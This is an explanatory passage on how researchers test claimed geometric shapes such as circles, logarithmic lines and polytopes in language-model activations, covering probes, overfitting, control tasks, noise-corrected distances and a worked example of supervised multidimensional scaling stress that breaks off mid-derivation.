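# Cross-validated evaluation of representation geometry in language models

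## What does it mean for a language model to represent a concept as a shape?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or word fragment that might come next. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and representation geometry is the study of how these points are arranged. Researchers have reported that the points for the days of the week form a circle, that the points for numbers get closer together as the numbers grow, and that the points for categories form separate clusters. A real shape would be a clue to how the model handles a concept, which makes these reports useful for interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes from its internals. But it is easy to mistake an artifact for a real shape. The points lie in a space with thousands of dimensions,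 so researchers have to project them into two or three dimensions to see them, and the projection itself can create the shape they see. Cross-validated evaluation guards against this by fitting the projection on some of the data and measuring the shape on the rest.

### From a sentence to a point

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) studied how models handle dates. One of its prompts begins "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January". In the next two sentences, two other people take buses on other dates. The prompt ends with an unfinished line, "The first person that took a bus was". The correct continuation is one of the three names. Suppose it is Anna.

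A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model). Each layer recomputes every token's vector, mixing in information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Tiblias and colleagues worked mostly with models of two to three billion parameters, in which an activation has roughly two to three thousand numbers.

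Even this short prompt yields about a thousand activations, so a researcher has to choose a site, meaning a token position and a layer. Tiblias and colleagues examined every layer at three positions: the last token of the date ("January"), which is the earliest point at which both the day and the month are available; the last token of the prompt ("was"), where the model is about to produce a name; and the name itself. The choice of site matters a good deal, and so does the prompt, so a description of the shape of dates is incomplete without both. At the end of the prompt in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, the dates formed a circle when the question was who came first, and clusters when the question was who did something in a given season.

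A single activation is a point and has no shape, so Tiblias and colleagues wrote about two thousand prompts of this form with random names, actions and dates. They kept the ones the model answered correctly and used up to 500 per model and task. Each activation's label is the date of the correct answer, rescaled so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1. Anna's date, 16 January, becomes about 0.04.

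### Probes, projections and feature manifolds

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the usual method, which is to collect activations, label them, train a classifier to predict the labels, and take good performance as a sign that the language model has learned something relevant to the property. A probe on Anna's prompt might take the activation at "January" and output the month. If it succeeds, the month can be recovered from the activation, but this doesn't by itself show how the twelve months are arranged relative to each other.

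A projection, written W, is a linear map from activations to a few dimensions. It is a table of weights with one row for each output dimension, and each output coordinate is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation. If W has three rows, it turns the activation at "January" into three coordinates that one can plot. Some probes are also projections. For example, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained a "circular probe", a projection to two dimensions whose weights are chosen to put each weekday as close as possible to its own point on a unit circle.

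The activations for the values of one concept form a shape called the feature manifold. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of values together with a distance between any two of them. For dates, the distance is the number of days the shorter way round the calendar, so 27 December and 16 January are 20 days apart, rather than the 345 on a straight line from January to December. The paper's basic hypothesis is that the map from values to representations is one-to-one and continuous. If so, the manifold has the same topology as the concept, so a span of years gives a curve, the calendar gives a closed loop, and seven separate values give seven separate points.

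The loop doesn't have to be round, because topology allows any amount of stretching and bending. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that the loops and curves they plotted are distorted versions of circles and straight lines. They also prove that lengths along the manifold are proportional to lengths in the concept if the similarity of nearby representations depends on the distance between their values. But this result is about distance along the curve, whereas a projection uses straight-line distance. So "dates lie on a circle" has a weak reading, that the dates form a closed loop in calendar order, and a strong one, that the distances between the points are those of a circle. The methods in the following sections test the strong reading.

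### Three reported shapes

The circle is the best-known case. Engels and colleagues found weekdays and months arranged in calendar order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They found the same arrangement in Llama 3 8B on calendar arithmetic, where they could change a model's answers by moving its activation around the circle. Most points sat at the corners of a heptagon for weekdays or a dodecagon for months, with nothing in between, though phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the point slightly towards the neighbouring day.

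Researchers disagree about whether that amounts to a continuous circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and measured the shift for explicit clock times. It was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the point about as far. They conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states that happen to lie in a ring. Other concepts do seem to form continuous shapes. For example, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces a character count along a continuous curve in a six-dimensional subspace.

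AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) reported in *Number Representations in LLMs* that the spacing between represented numbers is close to logarithmic. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 10 to 100 equals the distance from 100 to 1,000, so large numbers are closer together than they would be on a linear scale.

The third shape is a polytope, a flat-sided solid. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) represent a category as a polytope with one corner for each member. Their poster, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, defines it as the convex hull of the members' vectors, the smallest solid without dents that contains them all. Under suitable conditions the polytope is a simplex (a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four), so no member lies between the others. The team checked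 the theory on the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning.

Two sources raise doubts about this result. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) accepts the geometry but attributes it to how often words appear near each other in text. A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, makes the stronger objection that the polytopes appear practically everywhere, "even at places they should not". If that is right, finding a polytope is not evidence about the concept.

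### Why a picture does not settle the shape

Researchers usually find these shapes with one of four methods for reducing many dimensions to a few. Each method uses a different criterion for what to keep.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points spread out most. It ignores the labels, so it displays the date only if the date is among the things that vary most at that site, and often other things vary more. With prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", Gupta and colleagues found that the first component was almost entirely clock time and that the ring of weekdays lay in the second and third. Someone who plots the first two components will miss the ring, and someone who tries pairs of components until a ring appears is choosing the plot because it shows the result they hoped for. A two-dimensional plot can also hide part of the shape. When Modell and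 colleagues plotted weekday and month representations from Mistral 7B in three dimensions, the loop seen in earlier two-dimensional plots also moved up and down along the third dimension.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) treats the labels as categories and finds the directions that best separate them. Given the months as labels, it separates January, February and the rest without using their order. Its plots tend to show clusters because it optimises for them.

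Partial least squares (PLS) treats the labels as numbers and finds the directions along which the model's activations vary most closely with them. If dates are numbered from 0 to 1, this favours a line with 1 January and 31 December at opposite ends. A circle can emerge only if the researcher first converts the dates into positions on a circle.

Classical multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from a table of distances between all pairs of points and places the points in a few dimensions so that those distances survive as well as possible. With ordinary straight-line distances between activations it gives the same picture as PCA, and it shares the same indifference to labels. (Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling, or SMDS, the method of Tiblias and colleagues, starts instead from the distances that a hypothesised shape would have.)

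The work on numbers shows how much can depend on this choice. AlQuabeh and colleagues summarised spacing by β, the factor by which the gap grows from one power of ten to the next. β is 10 for evenly spaced numbers, 1 for logarithmic spacing, and below 1 for even tighter compression. They projected activations onto one dimension with PCA and with PLS, each at the layer where it fitted best.

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
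|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

PLS gives a less compressed line than PCA in every model, and for Mistral-7B the two methods give different results on whether there is any compression, though the PLS value there is very unstable (standard deviation above 8). AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the difference to PLS, which pulls the spacing towards that of the numbers it is fitted to predict, and they trust PCA. Their explanation is plausible, but it does not establish that the PCA line is the true one. That line captured only 31 to 60 percent of the variance, and for LLaMA-3.1-8B it did not order the numbers well.

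Putting numbers in roughly the right order is weak evidence of a number line. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues gave the models random strings of letters and assigned the strings arbitrary numerical values that grew with length. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, PLS ordered the strings as well as it ordered the numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for both. String length may be enough to explain this result, but if so, length may also explain part of the number line.

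Probes have a similar limitation. Some researchers found that linear probes recover numbers well and inferred that the numbers are spaced linearly. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that the probes' success is also compatible with logarithmic spacing, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches and a linear probe can succeed on it. That seems right, so a linear probe's success can't establish which spacing the model uses.

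These methods have no common scale. PCA is judged by the share of variance it explains, LDA by how well it separates categories, and PLS by how well it fits the labels. These measures cannot be compared with one another, so a researcher who finds both an attractive circle and an attractive row of clusters for the same dates cannot tell which fits better.

### Fitting and testing

A common scale is not enough if the researcher applies it to the same points used to fit the projection. Suppose a driver records how long her trip to work took on five mornings, along with the temperature, the rainfall, the time she left and the number of lorries she passed. A formula with a weight for each of those four quantities, plus a constant, has five adjustable numbers, which is enough to reproduce all five trip times exactly, barring a coincidence in the data. On the sixth morning the formula may be half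 an hour out, because it was fitted partly to a delay caused by a broken-down van on Tuesday. A simpler rule, 25 minutes plus ten more if it rains, misses each of the five times by a couple of minutes and will probably miss the sixth by about as much.

The first five mornings are the training data, the data used to fit the formula. The sixth is test data, which played no part in the fit. The formula overfits, meaning that it matches accidents of the training data that do not recur, so its error is far smaller on the training data than on new data.

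A projection from activations to three dimensions has between six and nine thousand weights, and Tiblias and colleagues had at most 500 activations to fit them to, so the projection could overfit. Belinkov describes the same risk for probes, which may memorise their training data, so that their results reflect the probe more than the model. One precaution is to fit fewer weights. To avoid overfitting, Engels and colleagues fitted their circular probe to only the first five principal components, which reduced the probe to ten weights but assumes that those components contain the shape. Another precaution is to test on held-out data. For the manifolds they plotted, Tiblias and colleagues trained on half of the activations and tested on the other half.

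Researchers can also use held-out data to compare shapes. For the dates in the bus prompts, the candidates might be a line from January to December, a circle, and four clusters for the seasons. A researcher fits a projection for each candidate on some of the prompts, then applies it to held-out prompts and measures how much the distances between the projected points differ from those the shape requires. The difficulty is in defining this error so that it is comparable across lines, circles and clusters, and in knowing how large a difference in error has to be to favor one shape over another.

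## Why does geometry measured on the fitting data mislead?

A projection with thousands of weights, fitted to a few hundred activations, can put every training example exactly where a candidate shape requires, whether or not the activations contain that shape. The stress on those examples (the mismatch between the projected distances and the ones the shape requires) is then close to zero, but this is no evidence about the model. Noise is a separate problem because it makes points look further apart than they are, even without a fitted projection.

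### An exact fit to any shape

Any three points in a plane that are not all on one line form a triangle, and stretching, shearing, flipping, rotating and shifting the plane can turn that triangle into any other. The same is true for four points in three dimensions, and for n points in n − 1 or more dimensions.

The proof is short. Let X be the table of activations, with n rows (one per example) and d columns, after subtracting the average activation from every row. Let Y be the table of target positions, with n rows and one column for each output dimension, centred in the same way. A projection W that sends every example to its target satisfies

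X Wᵀ = Y.

1. Because of the centring, each column of X is a list of n numbers that sum to zero. Such lists form a space of n − 1 dimensions.
2. If d is at least n − 1, the columns of X will generally span that whole space (X has rank n − 1). Any list of n numbers that sum to zero is then a weighted sum of the columns of X.
3. Each column of Y is also a list of n numbers that sum to zero, so weights that reproduce it exist. Those weights are one row of W.

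This holds for any targets, including points on a circle in calendar or random order and the outline of a giraffe.

The word "generally" allows for one exception. No map can send two examples to different places if they have exactly the same activation, and a similar problem arises when one activation is a weighted average of others. Identical activations do occur at the very bottom of a model, where the vector for "January" does not yet depend on the other words in the prompt. In later layers, prompts with different names and actions give different activations, so the exception should be rare.

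Tiblias and colleagues use ten-fold cross-validation on 500 activations, which leaves 450 for fitting each projection. An exact fit to 450 examples requires 449 dimensions. Even the smaller models have several times that many, so an exact fit is possible.

If a fit is exact, the projected points are the target points, so the distances between them depend only on the labels and the candidate shape, not on the activations. The training stress is then zero for a line or a circle. It would be higher for a few candidates that cannot fit into three dimensions (365 dates cannot all be the same distance apart, for example), but by the same amount for every layer of every model, including a model with random weights. Ranking shapes by training stress would therefore only rank how easily they fit into three dimensions.

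### What ridge regularisation changes

With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many projections fit equally well, and the ordinary least-squares formula fails because it requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse. Tiblias and colleagues avoid this with ridge regularisation, which adds a penalty of α times the sum of the squared weights to the fitting error. They set α to 0.1 in all their experiments.

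The ridge penalty α makes the fit to the training data slightly worse by design. Along each separate direction of variation in the training activations, ridge multiplies the fit by s²/(s² + α), where s² is the sum of the squared training activations in that direction. So α has little effect in directions where s² is much larger than α.

The ridge penalty α can be too weak to prevent overfitting. Suppose the 450 training activations were pure noise, each made of 3,072 independent numbers with variance 1. The smallest squared singular value, s², would be about 1,170, so an α of 0.1 would shrink the fit by less than one part in ten thousand. A circle fitted to this noise would have a training stress below one hundred-millionth. If the variance were a thousand times smaller, the shrinkage would reach 8 percent in some directions, but the training stress would still be below 0.01.

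Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so ridge will affect them more than it does here. A larger α would also have more effect, but it would shrink real structure along with chance patterns. For any α, the projection still depends on the training labels, so the training stress remains too optimistic. Subtracting a constant can't correct for this, since the optimism may differ between candidate shapes.

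A projection that fits the training data exactly can still predict the labels of new examples well. Suppose we add a signal to the 3,072 noisy numbers along a single direction, equal to the label scaled to have ten times the standard deviation of the noise in any one number. The signal makes up only about 3 percent of the total variance. Many projections fit the 450 examples exactly, and ridge approaches the one with the smallest weights as α goes to zero. On new examples, that projection recovers the label shrunk by about 6 percent, with a random error of about a tenth of the label's standard deviation. It relies mostly on the strong direction and fits chance patterns in the training set with small weights spread over thousands of weak directions, where they add little error. Without the signal, the same procedure also fits the training data exactly, but its predictions for new examples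 are unrelated to their labels.

Training stress is zero in both cases, so only held-out data can distinguish them. When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels, held-out stress rose sharply, which is a good sign for their method.

### Random labels as a control

Researchers ran into this problem earlier when they trained probes to read grammatical properties from language models. The probes were often highly accurate, but it wasn't clear whether the models represented these properties or the probes had learned them during training.

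Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task that it could learn only by memorising. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the standard task of labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appeared. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

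| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the multilayer probe, a small neural network, learned arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better on the control version (93.0 percent) than on the real one (92.3 percent).

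The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Choosing a layer by accuracy may therefore select the one where memorising is easiest.

These scores come from sentences outside the training set, although Hewitt and Liang also used those sentences to decide when to stop training. A probe can predict random labels on new sentences because "dog" has the same random label in both sets. Once the probe has memorised a word's label, it labels that word correctly in any sentence, and it has to guess only for words that never occurred in training. Testing on held-out data therefore reveals that a pattern is due to chance only if the pattern does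 not recur in that data. For the bus prompts, the equivalent control would scramble the calendar once, so that 16 January took the place of 3 August in every prompt, and then check whether a projection could learn the scrambled calendar.

Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It did not reliably improve selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the multilayer probe's selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6, with almost no loss of accuracy.

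### Measuring the effort

Selectivity depends on settings such as the size of the hidden layer, so researchers have to search for good ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that also reflects how large a probe, or how much data, is needed to predict the labels well.

Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In one method, which Voita and Titov call the online code, she first sends the labels for 0.1 percent of the data uncompressed. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on that portion. She then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next portion, so a label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger portions until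 Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits sent is the description length.

If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe picks it up early and the remaining labels are cheap. If it has to memorise them word by word, the early portions are expensive, even if the final accuracy is high. Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers, and measured the length in thousands of bits:

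| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels (%) | Accuracy, random labels (%) | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

Layer 0 represents each word without its context. Probe accuracy there is higher for the random labels than for the real ones, but description length correctly shows that the real labels are better encoded. Description length was also stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy was not. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, led to the same conclusions. In layer 1, it gave 85 thousand bits for the real labels and 470 thousand for the random ones.

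The online code closely resembles held-out testing, since Alice only uses a probe to compress labels it was not trained on. It needs predicted probabilities, which a projection fitted to distances does not supply. The natural counterpart for a projection would be a curve of held-out stress against the number of training examples. If the structure is real, stress should fall after relatively few examples.

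### What a control score measures

Accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's argument assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success, because the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 by resetting the model's weights to random values. Control accuracy should have stayed the same if the assumption were right, but it fell from 69.6 to 45.7 percent for a multilayer probe and from 48.8 to 35.8 percent for a linear one, presumably because a trained model makes it easier to tell words apart. A low control score still makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a high score on the real task, but a difference in selectivity between two models could come from either the models or the probes.

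Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, express the ambiguity as an equation. A probe's average loss is

H(T) − I(T; R) + KL,

where H(T) is the uncertainty in the labels, I(T; R) is the information that the representation carries about them, and KL is the gap between the probe's predictions and the best possible ones. A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, and there is no practical way to compute the two terms separately. Zhu and Rudzicz also compare random labels with an alternative control that scrambles the representation, and show that the two have nearly the same error in theory. Their evidence that the two agree in practice is weaker. Over more than 10,000 probe settings the rank correlation was between 0.09 and 0.16, depending on the language. They count this as high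 agreement because measuring a single control in two ways, by accuracy and by loss, gives correlations about as low.

Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. But Belinkov points out that assigning each word a random label suits properties of words, and that it is less clear how to extend this method to whole sentences. Several recent experiments instead shuffle the labels across examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models chose between three classes with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.332, about what random guessing would give.

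Even a very flexible probe should give such a result, because a random label attached to one example doesn't help the probe predict the label of another. This kind of shuffling therefore checks for leaks in the procedure but, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, doesn't measure the probe's capacity to memorise. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels as a control and also guards against memorising by keeping whole types of scenario out of training, so that a probe has less chance to succeed by recognising a familiar setting.

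Sometimes shuffling the labels has to preserve part of their pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a state from a model's written reasoning back into the model will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat that control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

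### Double dipping

Fitting a projection and measuring its stress on the same activations is a case of the mistake neuroscientists call double dipping, a name associated with a 2009 paper by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines it as using the same data first to characterise the variables and then to draw statistical conclusions about them. In its example, a group of neurons' average response does not change after some manipulation. The researchers then split the neurons by how strongly they responded beforehand, and find that the weak responders now respond more strongly. But some of those neurons were weak only by chance, and would have returned to their usual level without the manipulation.

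The mistake seems to be common. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that circular analysis affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies in a decade, though the estimate uses a broader definition that includes presenting existing knowledge as a new discovery.

A researcher studying language models can double dip without refitting anything, for instance by trying every layer and reporting the best. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Its probes predict whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct. With shuffled labels, AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, which is about chance, but it reached 0.622 at the best layer in one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77,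 which is still higher, but the margin over chance is smaller than it would seem from the 0.488 average. Held-out data does not prevent this problem if the researcher uses the same held-out scores to choose the layer and to report the result.

### Noise makes distances too long

Prompts that mention January differ in their names and actions, so their activations scatter around a common centre. This variation comes from the prompts, unlike the measurement noise in a brain scanner, because a language model normally computes the same activation each time it reads the same prompt. To compare January with July, a researcher might average the activations for each month over n prompts and measure the distance between the two averages, each of which differs slightly from its month's true centre.

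These misses do not cancel out. If each of the d numbers in an activation has variance σ² across prompts, each number in an average has variance σ²/n, and each number in the difference between two averages has variance 2σ²/n. The squared distance adds up the squares of all d differences, so on average

measured squared distance = true squared distance + 2dσ²/n.

With d = 3,072, a variance of 1 and 20 prompts per month, the extra term in the squared distance is 307. Two months with identical centres would appear to be about 17.5 apart. True distances of 10 and 20 would appear to be about 20 and 27, so a ratio of two to one shrinks to 1.3 to one. As the noise grows, all the distances become nearly equal. Points that are all the same distance apart form a regular simplex, and a simplex is the shape that Park and colleagues proposed for categories. A researcher who averaged too few prompts could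 therefore find something close to a regular simplex for almost any concept.

The bias can also differ between pairs. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, this happens when some conditions are noisier than others, and it adds spurious structure to the geometry. If July had only five prompts in the example above, the extra term for January and July would be 768 instead of 307, and July would seem to stand apart from the other months.

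Holding out data is no cure by itself, since an average over held-out prompts is just as noisy. The remedy from neuroscience is to measure the difference twice and multiply. Split the prompts for each month into two halves. In the first half, the difference between the January and July averages is δ + ε₁, where δ is the true difference and ε₁ is noise. In the second half it is δ + ε₂. Multiply the two differences number by number and add up the products:

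(δ + ε₁)·(δ + ε₂) = δ·δ + δ·ε₂ + ε₁·δ + ε₁·ε₂.

The first term is the true squared distance. The other three average to zero because the two noises are independent and each has mean zero. An ordinary squared distance multiplies ε₁ by itself, and that product is never negative, so noise inflates the estimate on average.

Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, give this proof for any number of parts, multiplying the difference in each part by the average difference in all the others. They also give a formula for how much the estimate varies. For two months with the same centre and two halves of ten prompts each, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 11 around a mean of zero, if the numbers in an activation vary independently. The ordinary squared distance would average 307, with a standard deviation of about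 8. The cross-validated estimate is therefore slightly less precise, but it is centred on the right value. It can also be negative, which is strange for a squared distance. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* treats this as an advantage, because estimates scattered evenly around zero make zero a meaningful reference point.

Neuroscientists usually also rescale the measurements so that noisy or redundant ones count for less, which turns the distance into a Mahalanobis distance. *Representational models* calls the cross-validated version the "crossnobis" estimator. The rescaling requires an estimate of how the noise in every pair of measurements is related, and this estimate has no inverse when there are more measurements than observations. Ridge solves the same problem for projections. Diedrichsen and colleagues solve it here by shrinking the estimate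 towards one that ignores the relations between measurements. Work on language models would need to do the same with thousands of numbers per activation and a few hundred prompts.

The crossnobis estimator is not standard in language model research, and applications there are hard to find, if any exist. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares colour descriptions using ordinary cosine and Euclidean distances. There is no obvious technical barrier to using crossnobis, since researchers can generate as many prompts as they need, which is much easier than getting more scanner time. However, the two halves of the data must be independent. If the same names and sentence templates appear in both, the halves share some of their noise, and the product no longer removes that shared part.

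Held-out stress, by contrast, counts any noise that survives the projection as error, because two held-out prompts about the same date should land on the same point and the noise keeps them apart. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how tightly the activations follow a shape. But a poor held-out score can come from either the wrong shape or noisy activations scattered around the right one.

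## What is stress, and how is a hypothesised shape fitted?

Stress measures how badly a set of points matches a table of distances. In Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling (SMDS), the table holds the distances that a candidate shape requires, so stress measures how badly the activations match that shape. Lines, circles and clusters can therefore be scored on the same scale, though some quirks of the scale affect what the scores mean.

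### Stress in ordinary multidimensional scaling

Suppose someone uses multidimensional scaling (MDS) to draw a map of twenty towns from a table of driving distances. Because roads bend, no map can match every distance in the table. Stress measures the remaining mismatch between the distances on the map and those in the table.

Kruskal, in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis* (1964), required only that the order be right, so that towns further apart by road are also further apart on the map. His version of stress fits a rising curve to the relation between road distance and map distance, and measures how far the map distances lie from that curve. Researchers now often use a stricter version, normalised stress, which compares the distances themselves:

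normalised stress = Σ (original distance − map distance)² / Σ (original distance)².

The sums run over all pairs of points. Some researchers take the square root of the result, which changes the values but not their ranking.

The researcher chooses the number of dimensions, commonly by running MDS in two, three, four and more dimensions and picking the number beyond which stress barely falls (Van der Klis and Tellings, 2022, *Generating semantic maps through multidimensional scaling*).

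### What SMDS changes

Tiblias and colleagues define stress as

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two held-out activations, ‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ is the distance between them after projection, and dᵢⱼ is the distance that the candidate shape requires for their labels. The formula for the stress S has no square root. The reported score is −ln S, so a higher score means a better fit. A stress of 0.1 gives a score of 2.3, a stress of 0.01 gives 4.6, and halving the stress adds 0.69.

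This formula does not include the distances between activations before projection. Two prompts about 16 January may be far apart in activation space because they use different names, but W can map them to the same point without any penalty. In ordinary MDS, that would count as an error. A good score therefore means that the shape exists in some small part of activation space, but it does not measure how much of the activations' total variation the shape accounts for.

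The name can cause confusion because *Supervised multidimensional scaling for visualization, classification, and bipartite ranking* (Witten and Tibshirani, 2011) had already used it, and the abbreviation, for a different method. That method starts from measured distances between observations in two classes and places points to preserve those distances while tending to give one class higher coordinates than the other. The labels influence only the order of the points, whereas in the newer method they determine every distance.

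SMDS can only test shapes that somebody has already thought of, because a researcher has to supply the distances. The first version of the paper, *Shape Happens* (2025), had the subtitle "Automatic Feature Manifold Discovery in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling". The published title is more accurate, replacing "Automatic" and "Discovery" with "Hypothesis-Driven" and "Analysis", and the text now states that the method tests candidate shapes and does not discover new ones.

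### A distance function for each shape

The distance function turns two labels into a required distance. In the table below, δ is the absolute difference between the two labels, and λ is the difference between their natural logarithms. The last two columns apply each formula to dates, with 2 April labelled 0.25, 2 July labelled 0.5 and 31 December labelled 1.

| Shape | Distance function | 2 April to 2 July | 2 April to 31 December |
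|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Logarithmic line | λ | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 2 sin(πλ/2) | 1.77 | 1.64 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Clusters | 0 if the labels are equal, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 |

The semicircle is for concepts that follow a curve from one end to the other, as researchers have reported for the years of the twentieth century. The circle and semicircle formulas give the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1, not the distance along the curve, because stress compares these distances with straight-line distances in the projection.

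A seventh candidate, the discrete circle, counts steps along the ring. Its formula is min(δ, M + 1 − δ), where M is the largest label. If the months are labelled 0 to 11, December and January are one step apart. The formula needs whole-number labels like these. If the labels run from 0 to 1, M + 1 − δ is never smaller than δ, so the distance is always δ, as it is on a line.

The logarithmic formulas also need care. 1 January is day 0, and 0 has no logarithm, so the date has no place on a logarithmic line. Tiblias and colleagues do not explain how they handle it. Even without that date, a logarithmic line is an odd hypothesis for a calendar, because it puts 2 and 3 January as far apart as 2 July and 31 December. The logarithmic semicircle folds back on itself once λ exceeds 1, which is why 31 December is closer to 2 April in the table than 2 July is. When λ is between 2 and 4, the distance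 is negative. The formula makes sense only if the researcher first rescales the logarithms to span no more than 1, and the published scores for this shape are good enough to suggest that the code does so.

The circle treats the labels 0 and 1 as the same point. For dates, this merges 31 December with 1 January, an error of only one day. But one task, identifying who did something in a warm or cold month, has only two labels. If these are 0 and 1, every required distance is zero, and calculating stress would mean dividing by zero. This probably explains why the circle's published score on this task is 0.000 for all seven models in the table, while every other shape gets the same high score.

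### From labels to a projection

Four dates a quarter of a year apart are enough to work through the algorithm by hand. The candidate shape is the circle.

1. **Label the dates.** 1 January, 2 April, 2 July and 1 October get the labels 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

2. **Compute the squared distances.** Neighbouring dates should be 2 sin(π/4) = 1.414 apart and opposite dates 2 sin(π/2) = 2 apart. The squares of these distances are:

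| | 1 January | 2 April | 2 July | 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 April | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 July | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 October | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

3. **Double-centre the table.** From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. All of these means are 2, so 0 becomes 1, 2 becomes 0 and 4 becomes −1. Each entry is now the dot product of two positions measured from the centre. The 1s on the diagonal mean that every date is at distance 1 from the centre, the 0s that neighbouring dates are at right angles, and the −1s that opposite dates point in opposite directions.

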